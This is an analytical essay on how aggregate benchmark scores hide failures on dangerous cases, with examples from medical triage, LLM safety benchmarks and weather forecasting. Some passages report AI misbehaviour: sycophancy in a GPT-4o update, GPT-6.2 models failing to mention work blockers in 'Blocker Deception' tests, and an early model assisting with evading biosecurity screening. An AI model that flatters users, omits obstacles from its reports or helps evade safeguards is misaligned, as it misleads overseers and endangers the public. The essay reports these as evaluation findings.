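A survey suggests that the usual definition of success is also wrong. Many sepsis models are trained to predict when a patient will meet a formal definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports the answers of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition. A model could therefore predict the official onset several hours ahead and still give doctors no new information.

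One study of sepsis prediction may show a masked reversal. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the JAMA study compared Epic's model with older, simpler scores. Epic's model was more accurate at its highest thresholds, but it missed more real cases and was slower to flag them. However, raising any model's threshold makes it miss more cases, so this may reflect the thresholds used rather than a difference in how well the models predict sepsis.

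### Does a model that finds more melanomas have to be less accurate?

One remedy for training a model on a score that counts every error equally is to change the score. Barata and colleagues (2023) tried this in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*. Experts set a reward or penalty for each combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with a larger penalty for missing a melanoma than for a false alarm over a harmless mole. The researchers then trained a model to maximize its total reward.

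Compared with a model trained in the ordinary way, it raised recall for melanoma from 61.4% to 79.5%, with about the same overall accuracy. The ordinary model missed nearly four melanomas in ten, a failure hidden by its overall score. This isn't a masked reversal, because neither model was clearly ahead overall, but accuracy alone gave no good basis for choosing between them.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

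The best-known recent result comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which Ramaswamy and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes, and ran each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether there were barriers to getting care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. The service had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once.

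The AI did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department. The figures in the paper's abstract, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, are the shares it got right, though some news outlets have reported them as error rates.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the evidence for this hidden failure comes from very few cases. Only four of the 60 vignettes had "emergency department now" as the single right answer. Two described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each condition appeared once with measurements such as laboratory results and once with symptoms only. ChatGPT Health under-triaged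 the patient in 33 of its 64 answers to these four vignettes, which gives the 52%. It did so in 28 of 32 answers about asthma but only 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also suspected that the test's format was to blame. The original prompts required the service to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers ran one version of each vignette through six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged which letter each free-text answer corresponded to.

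| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Overall accuracy | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, as in the original test | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the original prompts, all eight errors on emergencies were on the asthma vignette without measurements. With free text and a patient's wording, the under-triage rate was close to the original 52%. But every answer counted as under-triage was only one level below the correct urgency, and many recommended same-day care and a trip to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading. The judging models were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore this conditional advice.

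Overall accuracy barely reflects these changes. Replacing the letter with free text on the original wording lowered it by about a point but more than doubled the under-triage rate. The four emergency vignettes make up a fifteenth of the test, so even large changes in their results barely move the average. Between the first and last rows, overall accuracy falls by 3.1 points, about 2.2 of which come from those four vignettes.

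The reply makes it hard to defend 52% as a general estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to the service and tested other models. They suggest comparing their 16.7% with ChatGPT Health's results on the same versions of the four vignettes, where it under-triaged one. That comparison favors ChatGPT Health, because it got the asthma vignette without measurements right in only one of 16 versions, which happened to be the version they used. On the asthma vignette with measurements, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of the 16 versions, while the six other models were right every time they saw the original prompt.

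The choice of version may also make the other models look better than they are, because a model's recommendation can change between versions of the same vignette. In a separate check, the researchers gave two models all 16 versions of the two vignettes without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions.

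There is also disagreement about the right answer. The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the doctor who audited the reply did not agree that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer. If that doctor is right, most of the 52% disappears, because it consists mainly of asthma answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. They would like future tests to let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers, which seems a better test of a chatbot than either format used so far.

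An earlier experiment in the same paper contains a masked reversal, though the paper doesn't describe it as one. The researchers wrote 17 scenarios of their own and tested five models on them with forced letter answers. They then ran the asthma scenario 25 more times per model in each format.

| Model | Accuracy on all 17 scenarios, letter answers | Asthma right, letter answers | Asthma right, free text |
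|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

When models answer with a letter, those that do better overall do worse on the asthma emergency. This reversal disappears when they answer in free text. It also rests on one scenario, and repeating that scenario 25 times doesn't show how models would do on other emergencies. Still, the reversal could affect a developer whose software needs a letter or a category from the model, as triage software often would.

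### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

A proper check for masked reversals needs many systems and more than four emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used 112 vignettes covering conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders, with 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked each one. For each vignette, the chatbots received one long message containing all the relevant facts and chose an urgency level.

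The results are below, in order of accuracy. Overall accuracy is the average across the four levels, so emergencies make up a quarter of it. A few answers are missing for the two Grok models. The last column counts over-triage, where the chatbot recommended more urgent care than the case needed.

| Chatbot | Overall accuracy | Emergencies missed | Other cases over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 71.8% | 1 of 26 | 30 of 83 |
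| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 1 of 28 | 35 of 84 |
| Grok-3 | 65.0% | 2 of 25 | 37 of 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5% | 2 of 28 | 40 of 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 1 of 28 | 44 of 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 0 of 28 | 48 of 84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.8% | 6 of 28 | 48 of 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 0 of 28 | 57 of 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.1% | 8 of 28 | 49 of 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 2 of 28 | 58 of 84 |
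| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 0 of 28 | 61 of 84 |
| Mistral Large | 43.8% | 0 of 28 | 63 of 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 0 of 28 | 64 of 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 0 of 28 | 64 of 84 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 0 of 28 | 65 of 84 |

If anything, the more accurate chatbots tended to catch fewer emergencies, with a rank correlation of about −0.56 between accuracy and emergency recall. The five most accurate chatbots each missed one or two emergencies, and the five least accurate missed none. The pattern is much the same when a panel of 50 clinicians supplies the right answers. By that standard, Grok-4 is still the most accurate but caught only 85% of the emergencies, while GPT-5.4, the least accurate, caught them all.

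These are masked reversals in the raw figures, but there is little evidence for most of them. The top five made seven misses in total. Five were on the same vignette, about a person with panic disorder who could no longer eat properly or stay safe alone, and the other two were on a single vignette about delirium. If those two vignettes had been replaced with others, the top five might have missed nothing.

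The middle of the table is more convincing. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 have identical accuracy, yet Qwen3 missed eight different emergencies and DeepSeek missed none, which is very unlikely to be chance. In the best-supported masked reversal, Llama 4 Maverick is almost ten points more accurate than GPT-4o but missed six emergencies that GPT-4o caught. Some caution is still needed, because this is the most striking of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 chatbots.

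An upgrade can also improve accuracy while increasing the number of missed emergencies, or do the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but missed one more emergency. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, but the newer model missed two fewer. Differences of one or two cases could easily be noise, but a company that tracked only accuracy would have welcomed the first upgrade and regretted the second without checking missed emergencies.

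### When the more accurate chatbot is the right choice

All the errors on non-emergencies in this study were over-triage, so the choice between two chatbots again depends on k, the number of unnecessary escalations that do as much harm as one missed emergency.

Replacing Llama with GPT-4o would have avoided 6 misses but added 17 over-triaged cases, so GPT-4o is better if a miss is more than about 3 times as bad as an over-triaged case. Replacing Grok-4 with GPT-5.4 would have avoided one miss but added 34 over-triaged cases. A quarter of these vignettes were emergencies, far more than a public chatbot would see. If emergencies were 1% of cases and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than about 94 times as bad as an over-triaged case for GPT-4o to be better than Llama, and more than about 1,000 times as bad for GPT-5.4 to be better than Grok-4.

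Preventing one missed emergency may well justify 94 unnecessary escalations. A thousand is harder to justify, especially since the advice in every missed emergency in the study was still to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. Over-triage takes up appointments and may teach people to ignore the chatbot's warnings. However, most of the errors were only one level off, and telling someone to see a doctor next week when their routine appointment would do is not a serious harm. On these figures, I would not call Grok-4 the wrong choice merely because it missed one emergency.

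The trade-off may also be avoidable. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots were about equally good at ranking the cases by urgency, and differed mainly in their operating points, or where they drew the lines between levels. The researchers worked out a fixed correction for each chatbot to convert its answers into better-placed levels, then tested it on reworded messages about the same vignettes. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none of the 13 chatbots still available caught fewer emergencies. A hospital could therefore start with a cautious chatbot and correct its over-triage, although nobody has yet tested these corrections on new cases.

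Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, on the vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with ChatGPT Health's 52%. All of its errors came from vignettes without measurements, where the rate was 25%. OpenEvidence looks much safer on those four vignettes, but without its overall accuracy we can't tell whether this is a reversal or OpenEvidence is better throughout.

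### Harm from advice that leaves something out

Triage tests cover only how soon a patient should be seen. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested the advice itself. They took 100 real cases in which a family doctor or other generalist had asked a specialist for help. They then listed the tests, drugs, referrals and other steps that somebody might plausibly recommend, 4,249 across all the cases. Specialists rated how much harm a doctor would do by wrongly taking or omitting each step.

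In the 2026 version of the study, the share of cases in which a model's advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for a baseline that always recommends doing nothing. In the 2025 version, the worst model reached 22.2% and the baseline about 29%. The baseline gives the same advice in both versions, so the benchmark must have changed, and the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

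Omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test, made up 76.6% of severe errors in the first version and over 80% in the second. A score based only on what a model recommends can't detect them. The 2025 version included such a score, called Restraint, which is the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than merely debatable. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest Restraint of the 31 models, at 69.3%. It also had the lowest Completeness, which is the share of cases in which a model recommended every crucial step, at 28.2%. If Restraint were the headline score, the top-ranked model would be the one that most often left out a crucial step.

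The 2025 version also compared its results with other benchmarks. Its Safety score, which weights errors by severity, correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, correlations of that size mean that a little under three in ten pairs of models would rank in one order on the general benchmark and the opposite order on Safety. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, had no significant correlation with Safety but correlated with Restraint at 0.51. No outside benchmark correlated significantly with Completeness, so a hospital that picks a model by its exam results learns very little about what the model will leave out.

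The severe-harm rates are evidence of hidden failures in models that do well on exams. The correlations suggest that reversals are also common, but they compare results from different tests, so they can't show that one model beats another on average across a set of cases but does worse on the dangerous cases in that set. The better general models were also safer on the whole, which offers some reassurance to a buyer who has no other information.

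Whether doing nothing is more harmful than using the worst models depends on how severe errors are counted. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that doing nothing produced more harm than every model they tested. That is true of the share of cases with at least one severe error, but not of the total number of severe errors. Doing nothing resulted in 29, while the two worst models made about 40 each, because a model can make several in one case.

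The 2026 version combines precision and recall in a single score that counts one severe harm as much as 24 mild ones. The researchers chose this weight because nearby weights ranked the models in much the same order. That doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a hospital may reasonably want a different weight. The cases came from outpatients with puzzling but mostly not urgent problems, so a low rate of severe harm here doesn't show that a model would be safe in an emergency department.

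## Do overall safety scores for language models hide reversals?

A safety score for a language model usually measures how often the model complies with harmful requests. Researchers write a set of prompts, such as a request for a phishing email, and sort them into categories of harm. They give the model each prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, marks the reply as safe or unsafe. The overall score averages those marks, and it can hide a reversal for the same reason accuracy did with the clinic's messages.

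### Weights that nobody chose

A plain average gives more weight to categories with more prompts. HarmBench is a well-known set of 400 harmful requests. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) lists the number of prompts in each category and measures how much each category's harmful rate moved when the judge's instructions changed.

| Category | Prompts | Weight in a plain average | Largest change from rewording the judge's instructions (points) |
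|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 25% | 39.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 17% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 16% | 3.1 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 16% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 14% | 4.3 |
| Harassment | 25 | 6% | 0.0 |
| Other harm | 22 | 6% | 1.6 |

Copying protected text therefore counts nearly twice as much as helping with chemical or biological harm. Suppose model A's safety rate is 20 points higher than model B's on copyright and 30 points lower on chemical and biological requests, and the two are otherwise equal. A gains 5.0 points overall from copyright and loses 4.2 from chemical and biological requests, so it looks like the safer model. If the seven categories had equal weight, B would lead by 1.4 points. Equal weighting isn't neutral either, since it treats copying a song as being as harmful as helping with a poison.

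### How much depends on the judge?

Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply each version to the same replies from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this spread came from surface wording, because even instructions of the same type gave results up to 20.1 points apart.

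The ranking was much steadier, because a strict judge tends to be strict with every model. DeepSeek V3 came last with all 12 versions of the instructions. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nine versions, a lower rate with two and the same rate with one. On average, switching from one version to another reversed the order of only 5% or 6% of pairs of models. In a second experiment, which varied the judge as well as the wording, the figure was 13%.

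Most of the variation came from the copyright category, which could change the overall harmful rate by about 10 points, while the other six categories together could change it by less than 3. Results for severe categories varied less, but the changes could still be large relative to a low harmful rate. The rate for chemical and biological requests averaged 5.5%, so a change of 4.3 points could roughly double it. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so we can't tell from the study which wording was right.

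Judges disagree more when their definitions of harm differ. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran the prompts from five safety benchmarks through 13 open models. The benchmarks' categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark's judge then marked all the replies, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and judge. The ForbiddenQuestions judge marked 97% of the replies to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, but the JailbreakBench judge marked about 12% of them as unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions judge counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench judge requires specific harmful details.

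Changing the judge altered the models' unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation of 15.5 points versus 9.9). The difference is borderline with only 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

They also ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions judge. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, especially for models with extra training in a field such as finance or medicine. One finance model's rank ranged over nine of the 13 places. A buyer who uses one benchmark to choose between two mid-ranked models may simply be picking the one that suits that benchmark's judge.

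Even two scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original evaluation disguises the requests with 16 attack methods and uses a classifier to judge the responses. The version on Stanford's HELM leaderboard makes the requests directly and uses a different judge.

### Is a model that is safe on fraud also safe on privacy?

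Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared rankings within single categories of harm. The first column of figures below gives the rank correlation between different benchmarks for the same category. The second gives the rank correlation between that category and the other categories of the same benchmark.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
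| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Benchmarks agree fairly well on how models rank for concrete harms such as fraud, but poorly for harms that depend on context, such as privacy violations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 17% of model pairs would rank in opposite order on two benchmarks' fraud prompts, compared with about 40% on their privacy prompts. Some privacy prompts are questions about how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent, and judges differ on whether discussing that is harmful. The researchers also matched categories by name, so "privacy" may cover different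 requests in different benchmarks.

The second column is more relevant to masked reversals. At a correlation of 0.69, about a quarter of model pairs would rank one way on privacy and the opposite way on another harm in the same benchmark. For fraud, it would be about a fifth. So a model that is safer on one kind of harm is usually, but far from always, safer on others. The correlations are probably inflated, because three of the 13 models had their refusals removed and would do badly on almost any safety test.

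Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't give each model's score in each category, so we can't tell from their results which pairs switch. Judging by those results, a reversal on fraud would probably appear on a second benchmark too, but a reversal on privacy or hate might not.

### Twenty models and ten kinds of harm

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, used software from the company Aymara to test commercial models on ten kinds of harm, with 20 to 25 usable prompts for each. The average safety score was 73.2%. Scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R, and varied even more by kind of harm. Models gave safe replies to 95.7% of the prompts about misinformation, 79.5% of those about self-harm, and 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation.

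After correcting for the number of comparisons, Contreras found no model significantly safer than any other. That result is weaker than it sounds because the statistical test treated the very large differences between kinds of harm as random noise. Two models therefore had to be about 40 points apart for the difference to count as significant. Comparing models on one kind of harm at a time removes most of that noise, and a rough recalculation from the published averages lowers the threshold to about 21 points. By that standard, Claude Haiku 3.5 is clearly safer than Command R, but the top six models, which are within about three points of one another, still can't be distinguished.

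In the same figures, individual scores still vary by about 13 points after allowing for each model's overall level and the difficulty of each kind of harm. With that much variation, two models 5 points apart overall would switch places on nearly four in ten kinds of harm, and two models 20 points apart would switch on about one in eight. Some of this variation is chance, because there are so few prompts that a single reply changes a score by 4 or 5 points.

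Contreras's tables of averages and extremes are enough to identify some of the pairs. On the 22 privacy and impersonation prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 (second overall), GPT-4.1 (fourth) and GPT-4.1 Nano (fifth) were each safe on seven, while Gemini 2.5 Flash (eighth) and Grok 3 (13th) were each safe on at least nine.

| Lower overall, safer on privacy | Higher overall, less safe on privacy |
|---|---|
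| Grok 3 (68.7%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (86.0%), GPT-4.1 (85.5%), GPT-4.1 Nano (85.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (78.5%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (86.0%), GPT-4.1 (85.5%), GPT-4.1 Nano (85.3%) |

These six pairs switch order in the raw figures, but they are poor evidence of a safety problem. The gap within a pair may be as small as two replies, and the automated judge disagreed with a human rater on about 7% of the replies they both marked. The category is also less severe than it sounds, since one of its prompts asks for song lyrics to pass off as Adele's. Claude Haiku 3.5, the model with the best overall score, also scored best on privacy, with 10 of 22.

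For self-harm, a more serious category, the paper includes two replies that run counter to the overall scores. Asked for discreet ways to purge after eating, GPT-4.1 Nano gave tips, while Mistral Large 2, which scored lower overall at 69.7%, declined and suggested professional help. But Contreras chose these replies to illustrate a safe and an unsafe answer, and one prompt can't show which model is safer on self-harm in general.

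### Less gender bias, more guessing about appearance

The evidence is stronger when researchers compare a model with an altered version of itself on hundreds of questions. Paraschou and colleagues made this comparison for the three models they trained to avoid gender bias. They call the result Simpson's paradox, though strictly it is a masked reversal. The figures for questions about physical appearance show how the overall score could rise while the models became more likely to guess. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

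| Model | All questions | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 88.8% → 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 57.6% → 43.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 88.1% → 85.7% |

An error on an unanswerable question means picking a person without evidence. Before the training, the models often declined to pick anyone even when the text gave the answer, which the researchers attributed to excessive caution. The training seems to have made the models more likely to pick someone, at least on questions about appearance, whether or not the text supported a choice.

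For Llama, this meant about 165 more right answers on the answerable questions and 113 fewer on the unanswerable ones. The original model is therefore better if a stereotyped guess is more than about 1.5 times as bad as an error on an answerable question. In software that screens job applicants, for example, a stereotyped guess could easily be that much worse.

An evaluator had to split the results by both attribute and question type to find the problem. Splitting them only into answerable and unanswerable questions would have hidden it, because average accuracy on unanswerable questions rose by about 3 points in each model. Gains on attributes such as race and age outweighed the losses on appearance. Llama also got significantly worse on unanswerable questions about disability and sexual orientation.

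### Two releases by OpenAI

Developers make the same kind of comparison when they decide whether to replace a model with a newer one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such decision that went wrong. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

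Before the update's release, results from OpenAI's offline tests of general behavior and skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' impressions.

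Sycophancy had a weight of zero in those tests, so it could not have lowered the score. The trial with users was worse than uninformative, because sycophancy may have helped the update win. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it acknowledges that such ratings can favor agreeable answers. People who like being agreed with would also tend to prefer the sycophantic version in a trial.

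This was probably a masked reversal between the old and new versions, with most of the harm falling on people who were distressed or about to do something rash. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of sycophancy for either version, so the size of the reversal is unknown. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a release if the model behaves poorly, even when the trial results look good.

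In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But OpenAI also had two tests of whether a model mentions an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file, and in these the new models failed to mention it more often. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on a test called "Blocker Deception", which is presumably one of the two.

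An average over all the alignment tests could easily have hidden this, but OpenAI reported the two results separately. It released the models anyway, and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. Whether that was the right decision depends on what people use the models for. Someone who reads every line of the output will probably notice that a file was missing, but a company that lets an agent work unattended may act on a report that doesn't mention it. If the company uses the model outside Codex, it may also need to write similar instructions itself.

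SecureBio, an outside tester, found a more dangerous fault in the same model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. One benchmark contained requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions, but the early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

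Versions with the full set of safeguards refused these requests throughout, so the fault probably never reached the public. But a test of the complete product would have missed it, because the filters blocked requests that the model itself failed to refuse. If someone had later bypassed the filters, little else would have stopped them.

### Being right every time

A score can also hide how reliable a model is on a single question. Most benchmarks ask each question once, so a model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten will usually get full credit for it.

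A stricter standard gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly on every one of several tries, and this can change the order of two models. If p is a model's chance of answering a given question correctly on one try, and the tries are independent, then

share of questions right on all k tries = average of pᵏ over the questions.

Suppose model A has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B always gets 95% of the questions right and always gets the other 5% wrong. A scores higher with one try per question, 97% to 95%. If a model must get a question right on every try, A drops to 94.1% with two tries and 73.7% with ten, while B stays at 95%.

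HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, has a related measure for answers that earn partial credit, a worst-of-k score that counts only the worst of k replies to the same question. Repeating a question word for word can still miss some inconsistency, because patients describe the same symptoms in different ways. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's advice changed between versions of the same asthma case.

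The right value of k depends on how many chances a failure has to do harm. A patient who asks about chest pain once is better off with A, unless A handles chest pain no better than B, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking. If a model refuses each attempt with 97% probability, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is 26% after ten tries and 95% after a hundred. For requests like these, a safety score based on one try per prompt can rank the wrong model first even if it weights every category correctly.

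## Does ranking models on the rare cases alone solve the problem?

An average over all cases can hide failures on the dangerous ones, so an obvious remedy is to score models only on those. Researchers did this with weather forecasts in 2026 and started a dispute that was still going on in October.

Weather services use physics-based models and AI models. Physics-based models solve equations for how air moves, warms and cools. AI models use decades of past weather data to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and need far less computing to make a forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs HRES, which many forecasters consider the leading physics-based model.

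Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. From it they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells. Anything beyond those limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell is counted separately, twice a day, so a single heatwave can produce many records. Even so, only about one in 1,100 cases was a heat record.

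The researchers measured the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) at lead times, or how far ahead a forecast is made, in multiples of 12 hours. Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models beat it on wind at nearly all of them. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days.

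The AI models also forecast too few records. They predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have trouble forecasting values beyond the most extreme ones in their training data. KIT's press release, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), quotes Zhang as saying that "for high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI".

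The researchers selected the cases by what the weather turned out to be, which can rank a worse model first. So this apparent reversal on deadly events, hidden by the aggregate score, may not be real.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

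Suppose a town's record temperature is 40°C, and the weather maps look the same on 100 days. The temperature reaches 36°C on 90 of those days and 42°C on the other ten, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be hotter. An honest forecaster predicts the average, 36.6°C, every day, while an alarmist always predicts 42°C.

| Mean squared error | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | 3.2 | 32.4 |
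| The 10 record days | 29.2 | 0 |

The alarmist is ten times worse overall but perfect on the record days, without knowing anything that the honest forecaster doesn't.

Lerch and colleagues got the same result in a simulation with three forecasters. The first knew everything that could be known in advance, the second always gave the long-run average, and the third, an "extremist", added 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction, when the standard deviation of the outcomes was 1. Over all cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the deliberately bad extremist ranked first. The problem disappeared when the outcomes were highly predictable, because the best forecast was then nearly right on the extreme cases too.

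Ranking alarms by recall alone has the same fault. If John Finley had forecast a tornado on every occasion in 1884, he would have caught all 51 tornadoes instead of 28, but raised 2,752 false alarms. In the psychiatric triage study, a chatbot that sent everybody to the emergency department would have missed no emergencies and tied for first place on that measure.

This problem arises when a slice contains only cases where the bad outcome happened, such as emergencies, tumours or broken records. Many slices are chosen by something known before the model answers, such as whether a driving picture was taken at night. These slices include harmless cases, so false alarms still lower the score.

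It also weakens one of the main arguments that AI models can't go beyond their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that even an ideal forecast of the average will be too low on cases selected for their high outcomes. Its errors cancel out over all possible outcomes, but the selection throws away the low ones. For a given state of knowledge and any threshold u that sometimes excludes an outcome,

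average of (forecast − outcome), over outcomes above u, is less than 0,

and raising u makes this average more negative or leaves it unchanged. The town's honest forecaster is 5.4 degrees too low on record days and 0.6 too high on the rest. So an error that grows with the size of the record doesn't, by itself, show that a model has a ceiling.

The dilemma probably doesn't explain all of HRES's advantage, though. Weather is much more predictable 12 hours ahead than ten days ahead, so the dilemma should matter least at short lead times, where HRES's advantage was largest.

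### Selecting by the forecast instead

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and wrote that the error on observed records should not be the only criterion. They also compared the models' precision, which accounts for false alarms. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for all three kinds of record and at every lead time.

The researchers also repeated the comparison on cases selected by the forecast, keeping only those where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. Selecting cases this way is sound in theory, because an honest forecaster's predictions of 42°C should be followed by 42°C on average. It also exposes the alarmist, who forecasts a record on all 100 days and so has all 100 scored. HRES again had the smaller error, even though the operational GraphCast had trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

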